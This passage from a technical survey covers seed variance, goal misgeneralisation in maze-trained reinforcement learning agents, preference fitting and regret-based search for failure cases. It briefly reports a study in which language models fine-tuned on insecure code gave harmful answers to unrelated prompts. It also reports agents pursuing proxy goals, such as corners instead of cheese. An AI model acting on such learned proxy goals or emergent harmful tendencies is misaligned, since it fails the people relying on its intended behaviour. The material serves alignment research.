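A researcher who wants to know whether one training method is better than another on average needs a different calculation. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the score across training seeds and $\Delta$ the true difference between the methods. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each method needs about

$$n = 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

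seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, measured a $\sigma$ of about 5 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point gain then takes 16 seeds per method, and a 2-point gain takes 99.

Small samples can also make results look more certain than they are. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) split ten runs of one algorithm with identical settings into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves differed significantly. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the first three runs on two of eight tasks happened to agree closely. The next 17 runs did not match them, and the confidence interval was wider with 20 seeds than with 3.

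In a test of goals, even a precise average can hide opposite preferences among the agents. If half the agents reach the gem first in 80% of episodes and the other half in 20%, the average is 50%, the same as if no agent had a preference. Plotting each agent separately, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did, avoids this problem.

### Checkpoints and procedures

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between a claim about one trained model and a claim about the procedure that produced it. "Agent-439 prefers the white gem" is a claim about a checkpoint. Testing that agent on more levels makes the claim more secure, and the behaviour of the other 511 agents is irrelevant to it. "Training on a white line produces agents that prefer white lines" is a claim about a procedure, and one checkpoint is only one sample of what that procedure produces, however many levels it is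 tested on.

To study procedures, Sellam and colleagues released 25 copies of BERT that differ only in their seed. They also proposed a way to calculate the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of seeds and test examples. In the maze example, a tester would draw 100 agents at random from the 100, allowing repeats, and draw 1,000 levels in the same way. The tester would then average the drawn agents' results on the drawn levels, and repeat the process many times. The spread of these averages shows how far the result might change with new agents and new levels.

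Many findings about agents' goals are about particular checkpoints. Mini and colleagues analysed only one maze agent for each size of cheese region, so a difference between two sizes may partly be a difference between two seeds. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also used one seed per agent when they found that shape tended to matter more than colour, though they argue that their many related training sequences partly make up for this. A claim about one checkpoint is relevant to someone about to deploy that model, but it may no longer hold after retraining.

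### Larger models

Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so researchers repeat the whole process with small models or only the last stage with large ones.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small language models on statements about the relative positions of cities. The models differed only in their seed and finished this *pretraining* with nearly the same error. Yang and Park then *fine-tuned* each model, training it further on the narrower task of calculating angles between four cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The median model scored 89% on new questions of this kind, but the models' best scores on questions that mixed the two groups ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 of the 278 reached 30%, and 2 of those were among the 27 models with the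 lowest pretraining error. Changing the fine-tuning seed generally mattered much less than changing the pretraining seed.

The same study used Pythia, a family of language models with ten public pretraining runs, each from a different seed, at several sizes. After fine-tuning on facts about invented people, the runs differed in how often they could combine two facts learned separately. Scores ranged from 21% to 32% with 160 million parameters (adjustable weights) and from 30% to 54% with 410 million. The runs look far more alike on standard benchmarks. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found only two outliers among 50 runs at five sizes. Both were 410-million-parameter models, so they may account for part of the wider range at that size. But even runs with similar benchmark scores agreed only moderately on individual questions.

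Larger models can vary less between seeds. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, took a model with 0.5 billion parameters, randomised its last layer with 80 different seeds and trained each copy further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, one cluster of copies stayed near zero on a multiple-choice test because they never learned the answer format, while another scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. With 1.5 billion parameters, all the copies scored roughly 25% or higher. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, report that predictions from different seeds converge late in training for larger models but not for smaller ones.

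Much larger models can still differ between fine-tuning seeds. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters to write insecure code, then tested whether they also gave harmful answers to unrelated prompts. They used two seeds per model. Two models became significantly more misaligned than copies trained on secure code on both seeds, and three did so on only one. For those three, whether a single run showed a significant effect would have depended on the seed. This does not prove that the two runs differed, because the effect pointed the same way on both seeds in all three models and fell short of significance on one.

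How much the seed matters also depends on what the tester measures. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to reason in Greek. Its accuracy varied more between three seeds than between any of the training recipes compared, but it reasoned entirely in Greek on all three seeds. Checking the variation in accuracy took one extra training run and overturned five conclusions the researchers had already written down.

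*MLToolBench* (2026) reports that the success rate of a 35-billion-parameter agent for machine-learning tasks barely changed with the seed. Three reinforcement learning runs with different seeds produced success rates of 42%, 43% and 44% on out-of-distribution tasks. The seeds changed the task order and action sampling, but every run started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. The runs therefore don't measure variation due to the pretraining seed, which was the larger source of variation in Yang and Park's experiment.

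## Mapping an agent's choices between pairs of objects

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents on one task and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Brown and Young trained 298 agents with many different training histories and tested each on 276 pairs. With that many choices from a single checkpoint, a tester can check whether the choices are consistent with one another and whether the agent's training history predicts them.

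Brown and Young's mazes are 8 × 8 grids in which each square is a wall with probability 0.2, and they discard any maze with an open square that the agent can't reach. The agent learns by PPO to reach a randomly placed object. The object is black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, plus sign, diamond or ring. Some agents learn to reach a single object, such as a red cross. Others go through a second stage with a different goal, starting from the weights they had at the end of the first. Brown and Young call the whole sequence of stages a *training pipeline*. Some mazes also contain a *distractor*, an object that is not the goal.

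Each agent is frozen for the test, and each maze contains two objects. A colour (green) and two shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond) that no agent met in training bring the total to 24 objects, or 276 pairs. Each agent plays 100 episodes per pair, which comes to about 8 million episodes across all agents. An episode can end at either object or at neither. The mazes and positions are random, so neither object is systematically closer to the agent.

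### One score per object

Brown and Young summarise each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. Every object $A$ gets a score $V_A$, and the probability that the agent goes to $A$ rather than $B$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}.$$

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Under this rule, the probability of choosing an object is proportional to $e^{v}$, where $v = V \ln(10)/400$. An agent that follows the rule is *Boltzmann-rational*: it usually picks the object with the higher value, but picks the lower-valued one more often when the values are close. Brown and Young treat "neither object" as one more competitor and fix its score at zero, so a negative score means that the agent tends to end the episode with nothing rather than go to that object.

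Suppose an agent chooses a red cross over a blue ring in 80% of episodes, or odds of 4 to 1, and chooses the blue ring over a black diamond equally often. Each preference corresponds to a 241-point difference in score, so the red cross scores 482 points above the black diamond. The formula multiplies the odds and predicts 16 to 1, or 94%, for the red cross over the black diamond, a pair nobody has tested. If the agent instead preferred the black diamond to the red cross, its preferences would form a cycle, and no three scores could reproduce them.

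A computer can fit scores to any set of choices, even a circular one, so the scores have to be tested on pairs that were not used to fit them. Brown and Young divided each agent's 276 pairs into four groups, fitted the scores to three groups and predicted the fourth. The scores identified the preferred object in 89.73% of held-out pairs, not counting pairs where the agent's preference was weaker than 55 to 45. The predicted probabilities were off by about 9 percentage points on average. If an agent's choices on different pairs were unrelated, the scores would have been right about half the time.

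### The tenth that the scores get wrong

Some of the errors may be due to chance. Most objects have negative scores, so in many pairs only a few of the 100 episodes may end at either object. If 20 do and the agent is indifferent, chance produces a split of 55% to 45% or wider 82% of the time. Any prediction for such a pair has a 50% chance of being right. If a fifth of the counted pairs were like this, they would account for all the errors.

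The formula can also fail when the choices contain no circle. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows this with three players, and the pattern also applies to objects. Suppose an agent chooses $A$ over $B$ and $A$ over $C$ 60% of the time, but $B$ over $C$ 95% of the time. The order $A$, $B$, $C$ fits every preference. But when all pairs have the same number of trials, Elo ranks objects by their total wins, and $B$ is chosen over $C$ so often that it gets the highest score. The fitted scores then predict that the agent will choose $A$ over $B$ only 44% of the time.

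The remaining errors could come from real circular preferences, or from preferences for an object that depend on what it is paired with. Running more episodes on the mispredicted pairs would help to separate both from chance errors, because only the chance errors would shrink. A tester could then look for circles among the well-measured preferences.

### What earlier training leaves behind

Brown and Young compare features by averaging the scores of all objects that share a colour or a shape. Shape usually outweighs colour. For example, an agent trained to reach a red cross strongly prefers crosses to red objects. But an agent trained on a red diamond strongly prefers red objects and only weakly prefers diamonds. Black has the least influence of the training colours, probably because the maze walls are also black.

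Preferences from the first training stage often persist after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly prefers blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. To test whether this held across agents, Brown and Young compared two-stage pipelines that differed only in one feature of the first goal. Agents valued a feature much more when it had appeared in the first stage, even though it was absent from the second.

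When the two goals share a feature, the agent values that feature more but learns less about the new one. An agent trained to reach a red object of another shape and then a red cross ends up valuing red more, and crosses much less, than an agent trained only on the red cross. In the training curves, performance usually drops when the goal changes and then recovers quickly. In some pipelines it doesn't drop, because the agent already goes to objects with one of the new goal's features. This suggests that the agent has little reason to learn the other feature. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*, where an animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

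The order of the goals matters when they share a feature. Agents often value crosses much less if the cross was in the second goal rather than the first. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

In the pipelines used for these comparisons, the second-stage mazes contained only the new goal, so a remaining preference for blue diamonds did not hurt an agent's performance. Old behaviour can disappear when later training works against it. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes simulated learners that acquire a rule of conduct and then train in a "sandbox" that pushes them to break it. In one comparison, a network that replayed its earlier experience almost always kept following the rule, while the network without replay broke it every time, on every training seed.

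### Simulating the training with ten numbers

Brown and Young also try to predict an agent's preferences from its training pipeline, without observing any of its choices. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden weights and simulates how training would change those weights.

Each object is a list $\phi$ of ten zeros and ones, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a one for "red", a one for "cross" and zeros elsewhere. Its value is

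$$v = \phi \cdot S w,$$

where $w$ holds the hidden weights and $S$ is a table of numbers, the *saliency matrix*, that controls how quickly training changes the value of each feature. It also allows training on one feature to change the value of another, as happens when an agent confuses two similar shapes.

At the start of training all ten weights have the same value. The simulated agent reaches its goal with probability $\pi = e^v/(1+e^v)$, and the method changes $w$ in 100 small steps to increase

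$$J = \pi + \tau h(\pi), \qquad h(\pi) = -\pi\log\pi-(1-\pi)\log(1-\pi).$$

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second is largest when $\pi$ is one half, and stops the value from growing for ever. In a maze without a distractor, each step moves the weights in the direction

$$\nabla_w J = (1-\tau v)\,\pi(1-\pi)\,S^{T}\phi.$$

The factor $1-\tau v$ shrinks to zero as $v$ approaches $1/\tau$, so learning stops there. If earlier training has already given the new goal a high value, little further learning occurs, which is how the model reproduces blocking. For a second stage, the method repeats the procedure with the new goal, starting from the weights learned in the first stage. To predict a choice between $a$ and $b$, it sets the probabilities of reaching $a$, $b$ and neither proportional to $e^{v_a}$, $e^{v_b}$ and 1, respectively.

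A simplified example shows how the stages interact. It assumes that all features start with a value of zero, that the model never confuses two features and that learning stops at $v = 1.5$. The strengths are 8 for "cross" and 4 each for "red" and "diamond", close to those in Brown and Young's fitted model. In each stage, the goal's value rises to 1.5, and its colour and shape share the increase in proportion to their strengths, so training on a red cross adds 0.5 to "red" and 1.0 to "cross". The last column gives the predicted choice between two objects that separate these features, excluding episodes that end at neither object.

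| Simulated training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross | Blue cross chosen over red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 62% |
| Red diamond only | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 32% |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 38% |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |

Training on a red diamond gives the red cross a value of 0.75 before the second stage, because it is also red. Only the remaining 0.75 can be shared, so "cross" gains 0.5 instead of 1.0. The value of "diamond" stays at 0.75 because nothing in the second stage lowers it. A distractor would change this, since the simulated training also reduces the value of the distractor's features.

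### Unseen kinds of pipeline

The real model has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all 298 agents: 55 in the saliency matrix, plus $\tau$ and the starting value of the weights. Brown and Young tune these until the simulated preferences resemble the observed ones, then predict the preferences of agents they left out of the fit. The table gives the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and observed probabilities of the three outcomes. A perfect prediction has a divergence of zero.

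| Method | Left-out pipelines, all kinds mixed | Fitted to one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probability for each outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The middle column of figures shows the most demanding test, because the model had no data on the effect of a second stage. Its error was still half that of the equal-probability guess. Using only the last stage gave a much larger error, which confirms that earlier training matters. Ignoring the order of the stages increased the error only slightly, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

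On the full data set, including the agents used for fitting, the model predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs with a clear preference. That fell to 79.03% when Brown and Young first removed the episodes that ended at neither object. Removing them doesn't change which object the model predicts, but it probably adds more pairs where the agent rarely reached either object, so the measured preference depends on only a few episodes.

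Each agent was trained with only one seed. Averages over many pipelines are also averages over many seeds, so one unusual run is unlikely to have produced the persistence effect. The red-diamond agent's preference for red, however, comes from a single checkpoint. Related pipelines can stand in for extra seeds only if their features are interchangeable. For example, a blue ring followed by a red plus sign resembles a red ring followed by a blue plus sign because red and blue have similar strengths in the fitted model (4.5 and 4.8). The shapes' strengths differ more, from 3.5 for the diamond to 8.9 for the cross.

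Having one seed per agent also makes it harder to judge latent policy gradients. Their error on the full data set is 0.151, against 0.092 for Elo scores fitted directly to each agent's choices. Some of that difference may come from the training seed, since two agents from the same pipeline can have different preferences but the method makes the same prediction for both. Retraining a few pipelines with ten seeds each would show how much of the difference comes from the seed.

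### Why shape here and colour there

Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred a yellow gem to a red line, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced much of that preference to the colour channel each agent had learned to use to detect its goal. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape influenced the agent's choices more than colour did, and they attribute this to their convolutional network, which scans an image for small patterns. Some earlier work supports this explanation. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018), a convolutional network's choices depended clearly on an object's shape and much less on its colour.

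But the network in the colour-driven mazes was also convolutional. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three types of network, one of them convolutional, on images whose colour and shape predicted the correct label equally well. On test images where colour and shape predicted different labels, all three types relied mainly on colour, and this held across ten sets of starting weights. The type of network alone therefore can't explain the difference.

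Image resolution is another possible explanation. In the largest of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, each square was only 2 or 3 pixels wide in the agent's view, too small to show a shape clearly. Brown and Young's squares were 16 pixels wide. But the squares in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's 5 × 5 mazes were about 13 pixels wide, and most of their agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

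The colour of the floor may matter more. On a black floor, an agent that finds a red cross through the red channel can't see a blue cross. Brown and Young's walls are black, so their floor must be some other colour. If it is white, a red object disappears from the red channel and appears as a dark shape in the other two, while a blue object appears as a dark shape in the red and green channels. A red cross and a blue cross then look identical in the green channel, and an agent that uses that channel would generalise by shape. Retraining the same agents on a floor of a different colour would test this conjecture. Scimeca and colleagues' coloured shapes were on a black background, which fits this explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a grey floor, which makes their lines visible in all three channels, removed the difference between the red and green lines when they tested each against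 the yellow gem. The grey floor also made many more agents lose competence.

The two results may not conflict. The finding that shape outweighs colour is an average over a few shapes and colours, and in Brown and Young's fitted model, red and blue are both stronger than the diamond. If all their training goals had been red or blue diamonds, they would probably have reported that colour outweighs shape.

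### Does a coherent ranking amount to a goal?

An agent whose choices match Elo scores perfectly behaves as if it assigns a value to every object. *Utility Engineering* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. It uses a model's choices between pairs of written outcomes to fit a utility, or numerical value, to each outcome. It treats a good fit as evidence of coherent preferences, and finds that larger models have more coherent preferences.

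Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that fitting utilities to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test. A model that prefers $A$ to $B$ should also prefer an improved $A$ to $B$. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 met the standard of never choosing a better version less often than a worse one in only 41.3% of cases. With reasoning, it did so in 58.6%. The test is strict, because one small drop across the seven versions counts as a failure, but it reveals inconsistencies that a good overall fit can hide.

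A maze tester could do something similar by moving the preferred object closer. If an agent chooses a red cross over a blue ring when both are ten steps away, it should still choose the cross when the cross is five steps away. Brown and Young's averages over random positions do not test this. A preference of 70% could mean that the agent chooses the cross 70% of the time in every maze, or that it always chooses the cross in some layouts and never in others. Layout can matter, since Mini and colleagues' agent was more likely to pursue cheese that was close by.

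An agent's choices can be coherent without motivating its other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven language models, and these predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the model's favoured outcome 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). When the models were simply urged to do well, judges preferred the resulting text 76.8% of the time, so the models were able to improve their work. In Brown and Young's mazes, by contrast, choosing an object means going to it, so the scores describe actions, but they don't show whether an agent would take a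 longer route to reach an object with a higher score.

A stable preference can also come from a learned routine. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, examines an agent trained on Procgen's Heist game, where it has to collect the blue, green and red keys in that order before the gem. In a test maze without locks, where the agent could reach any of the four objects, it still went to the blue key first 93% of the time. A tester who saw only these choices might conclude that the agent values the blue key most, even though the game rewards only the gem.

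The network's activity suggests another explanation. It rises in steps as the agent collects objects, so it reflects how far the agent is through the sequence. Adding a constant to all the activity in one layer made the agent go to the green key first 94% of the time, possibly because the change imitated a later stage of the game. Most of these results come from a single checkpoint, and the changes pushed the network outside its normal range. But the results are still a reason to test an agent's choices at several points in an episode. If its ranking of the objects changes after it picks up the blue key, a single score per object doesn't fully explain its choices.

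## Finding the rare layouts that separate two goals

A tester who suspects that a mouse is heading for the corner can move the cheese and watch. This is no help if nobody has guessed the proxy goal and few layouts would reveal it. If one level in 1,000 separates the two goals, a test on 1,000 random levels misses all of them with probability

$$(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.37.$$

If 1 in 1,000 randomly generated levels separates the two goals, a tester needs 2,995 levels for a 95% chance of drawing at least one that does. The tester might then see a single failure among nearly 3,000 successes and dismiss it as bad luck.

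Some failures are much rarer. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After 300,000 episodes of training, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A random test of 10,000 episodes would have shown no falls 91% of the time.

### Which levels can separate two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues give an exact definition of a distinguishing level. Let $V(\pi;\theta)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$ under the intended goal, and $\tilde V(\pi;\theta)$ its return under the proxy goal. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one:

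$$\arg\max_\pi \tilde V(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_\pi V(\pi;\theta).$$

A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best return under the intended goal. The definition is specific to one pair of goals. It is also one-sided, because it considers only whether an agent can lose intended reward by pursuing the proxy goal.

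Moving the cheese out of the corner usually creates a distinguishing level. But if walls enclose the cheese, every policy gets zero and the level can't separate the two goals. About 7% of the group's mazes with randomly placed cheese had this problem. If walls enclose the corner instead, no policy can reach it, so all policies count as equally good at the proxy goal, including one that avoids the cheese. That makes the level distinguishing by definition, but an agent that seeks the corner might still reach the cheese by wandering.

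### Average return and worst-case regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems about which policies training can produce. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of the training levels is $C$-distinguishing, rising to $\beta$ where the agent is used, and that all other levels are non-distinguishing. Returns lie between 0 and 1. Because training is never perfect, suppose only that it finds a policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

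The first theorem states that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, at least one such policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly in use and pays for it:

$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}})\ge\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{train}})-\varepsilon,\qquad V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{use}})<\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{use}})-\beta C.$$

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy goal on every level and loses more than $C$ on each distinguishing level. It loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$, which is no more than $\varepsilon$. In use, it loses more than $C$ on a share $\beta$ of the levels. With $\alpha=0.001$, $\beta=1$ and $C=0.9$, for example, it loses at most 0.001 on average in training and more than 0.9 in use. Training on average return therefore does not rule out such a policy. Whether training produces one depends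 on which rule is easier to learn.

The second theorem replaces the average with the worst case. Write $G(\pi;\theta)=V^*(\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$ for the policy's regret on a level, and suppose that its largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest that any policy could achieve:

$$\max_\theta G(\pi;\theta)\le\min_{\pi'}\max_\theta G(\pi';\theta)+\varepsilon.$$

If a trained policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable, its average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on every distribution of levels from the same space, however common the distinguishing levels become. This is because a policy that sees the whole level could in principle play each level perfectly, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. The trained policy's regret is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, and so on any mixture of levels. The argument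 doesn't depend on the proxy goal, so nobody has to guess it in advance. A proxy goal can survive only where pursuing it lowers the return by at most $\varepsilon$.

The guarantee covers only levels that the training method could search, and it requires the reward to be correct even on strange levels. It also weakens if the agent sees only part of its surroundings. For example, if two mazes look identical from the start but require opposite turns, no policy can have zero regret on both.

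### How rare is too rare

The group tested these ideas in three kinds of 13 × 13 maze. The last column gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed before the agent generalised as intended.

| Maze | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese in a random place | 10% |
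| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish on one square | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and every agent was tested on 256 distinguishing levels. Below the thresholds, agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels. On distinguishing levels, they went to the corner or the dish, or collected more keys than they could use, so their failures were not due to a lack of capability.

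The thresholds correspond to large numbers of levels. Training in the first two mazes ran for 200 million steps, in batches of 256 levels for 128 steps each, or about 1.6 million levels in total. When 1% of those levels had the cheese outside the corner, the corner-seeking mouse had trained on roughly 16,000 of them and still hadn't learned to look for the cheese.

In CoinRun, a 2% share of randomly placed coins was enough to remove most of the failures, which lies between the two thresholds in the table. These percentages depend on details of the task. The dish appeared in six channels of the agent's input and the cheese in only one, which made the dish easier to learn. When the dish also had only one channel, ordinary training worked fairly well even with small shares. Longer training also helped a little. With a share of 0.1%, the agent gradually stopped going for the dish after 200 million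 steps, but at lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not fix the problem.

The group compared ordinary training with two methods that select high-regret levels. Both store 4,096 levels on which the current policy seems to lose the most, and train on those. The simpler method, *prioritised level replay*, can store only levels that the generator produces. The other, *ACCEL*, also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited levels that have high regret. If the mouse ignores moved cheese, levels with moved cheese have high regret and soon make up a much larger share of training than of the generator's output. In the corner maze, every version of these methods worked when 1% of the generated levels had moved cheese.

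Measuring regret requires the best possible return on each level. The group tried two ways of getting it. One solves the maze exactly, giving a best return of $\gamma^{d-1}$ when the shortest path to the cheese has $d$ steps. The other uses the highest return the agent has achieved on that level. ACCEL with exact solutions generalised as intended in all three mazes at every share above zero, down to 1 in 100,000.

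The methods failed in two situations. The first was when distinguishing levels were very rare or absent. The store then held few or none, and ACCEL's edits moved walls and starting points but never the cheese. Once edits could also move the cheese, ACCEL succeeded even when the share of distinguishing levels was zero. The second was in keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it estimated regret from the best return so far. Chests are scarce on the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely collects many of them by chance. Its best return stays low, so the method estimates that little regret is left.

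### One maze and 122 places for the cheese

An average over distinguishing levels doesn't show where a policy fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore fixed the walls and the mouse's starting square in one maze and put the cheese on each of the other 122 open squares in turn. They ran the policy for 512 steps per position and coloured each square by the average return.

Agents trained with more distinguishing levels or more advanced methods did well with the cheese in more positions, but the maps also showed blind spots, where a mostly successful agent did badly. Differences in wall layout can't explain these blind spots, because only the cheese moves.

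Each map shows one wall layout and one checkpoint, from the first of eight training seeds. Episodes last up to 128 steps, so a square where the mouse never finds the cheese gets only four attempts. A low return can also mean that walls enclose the square, which readers can check on the maps.

A map like this is practical only for one object at a time. In the same maze, a cheese and a dish on separate squares allow 14,762 arrangements. Letting the mouse start anywhere else raises the number to 1.8 million, and a grid of 169 squares that can each be wall or floor has $2^{169}$ possible layouts. Nobody can try them all, so a tester needs a way to tell which are worth trying.

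### Predicting the choice from the layout

One way is to find features of a layout that predict the agent's choice, like the three distances that Mini and colleagues used for their maze-solving mouse. Their first account of the project, a blog post, used four features, which predicted 83.3% of held-out mazes correctly, compared with 69.1% for making the same guess every time. The fourth feature was the distance from the decision square to the top right corner. The mouse seemed more likely to take the cheese when this distance was greater, but the feature had the opposite effect when used alone.

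A reader, Dan Braun, warned that the features were correlated, which can make even the sign of an effect misleading. In a follow-up post, team members Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner tested 11 features one at a time. The puzzling one predicted no better than the constant guess, so they dropped it as a statistical artefact.

Their checks also weakened the project's claim that cheese that looks close attracts the mouse even when the walk is long. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese and the number of steps between them have a correlation of 0.886, so it is hard to separate their effects. Leaving out the straight-line distance reduced the accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%, and made no difference in a second batch of 10,000 mazes. Peli and Alex call the evidence for this influence weak. In 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, Mini and colleagues found that the mouse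 was more likely to take the cheese when it was near the corner and when the walk was short. The straight-line distance from the fork had no effect in three of the networks and the opposite effect in one.

The evidence for the number of steps is better, because it includes perturbations as well as correlations. Peli and Alex edited mazes by hand to lengthen the walk to the cheese without changing any straight-line distance, and this reliably made the mouse less likely to turn towards the cheese. They measured the first move at the fork instead of whether the mouse reached the cheese, because the policy picks its actions partly at random. A longer path therefore gives it more chances to take a wrong turn, even if the cheese influences its choices just as strongly.

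A tester can use a fitted model of this kind to rank untested mazes, then run the ones where it predicts that the mouse will ignore the cheese. The mouse's behaviour in individual mazes can still be surprising. In one maze, the mouse was three squares from the cheese when it turned away and went to the corner.

### Searching for failures

Uesato and colleagues automated this kind of ranking by training a neural network to estimate the probability of failure from an episode's starting conditions. Their fully trained agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learned from episodes recorded earlier in training, when the agents failed more often. To search for a failure, the method draws many random starting conditions, runs the agent only on the one with the highest estimated risk, and repeats this until the agent fails.

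They tested the search on five humanoid agents and five agents that drove a simulated car on generated tracks. In the median case, the search found a crash in the driving task after 5 episodes, while random testing took about 1,000. For the humanoid, the search took 33 episodes to find a failure, while random testing took about 110,000.

The method assumes that an agent's early failures resemble its late ones. That is plausible when the failure is falling over, but less so when it is pursuing a proxy goal. A half-trained mouse fails in long, winding mazes whatever it is looking for, so the network might learn to find difficult mazes instead of ones that separate the two goals.

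The failure rate in a search is much higher than in normal use, because the search favours risky levels. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by weighting each result. If the original generator produces level $\theta$ with probability $p(\theta)$ and the search runs it with probability $q(\theta)$, the estimated failure rate over $n$ episodes is

$$\hat P=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(\theta_i)}{q(\theta_i)}\,c_i,$$

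where $c_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A failure on a level that the search runs 50 times as often as the generator would counts as a fiftieth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased as long as the search has some chance of trying every level on which the agent can fail.

Another approach is to change the levels and keep the changes that hurt the agent. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, 2018) did this with agents that navigate three-dimensional mazes from a first-person view and had reached human level on average. The group optimised the structure of the mazes and found some, including surprisingly simple ones, in which the agents never reached the goal. Difficulty is unlikely to explain the failures in the simple mazes.

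Other agents also failed in the same mazes, including some with very different network architectures. A maze found by searching with one agent is therefore worth trying on others. If many agents fail in the same maze, the cause may be something their training levels had in common. But failing to find the goal doesn't by itself show whether an agent was lost or looking for something else.

### Regret as the target

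Searching for the lowest return leads to levels that no policy can solve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed this by changing their training methods to collect levels with low return instead of high regret. For most training mixtures in the corner maze, about 80% of the stored levels were soon unsolvable, compared with 18% of the mazes that the generator produces with cheese in the corner. The resulting agents did badly even on ordinary levels.

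Searching for high regret avoids the problem. If walls enclose the cheese, the best possible return and the mouse's return are both zero, so the regret is zero. If the cheese is 10 steps away and the mouse goes to the corner instead, its return is still zero, but the best possible return is 0.991 with $\gamma=0.999$, so the regret is also 0.991. The search would therefore choose the second maze.

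In most environments, nobody can calculate the best possible return. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, get round this by running a set of reference policies $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_m$ under the same conditions as the tested policy and taking the best of them:

$$\hat G(\pi;\theta)=\max_k V(\rho_k;\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)\le G(\pi;\theta).$$

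No reference policy can beat the optimal one, so the measured gap between a reference and the tested policy is a lower bound on the true regret. The references are standard hand-written rules for managing network traffic, and the tested policies are three finished controllers for video streaming, data transmission and sharing work between servers. For each controller, the search found conditions under which its performance was 43–64% below a reference's. One controller, Sage, slowed down far too much on a fast connection that occasionally lost data, transmitting 94% less than BBR, a common rule, under the same conditions.

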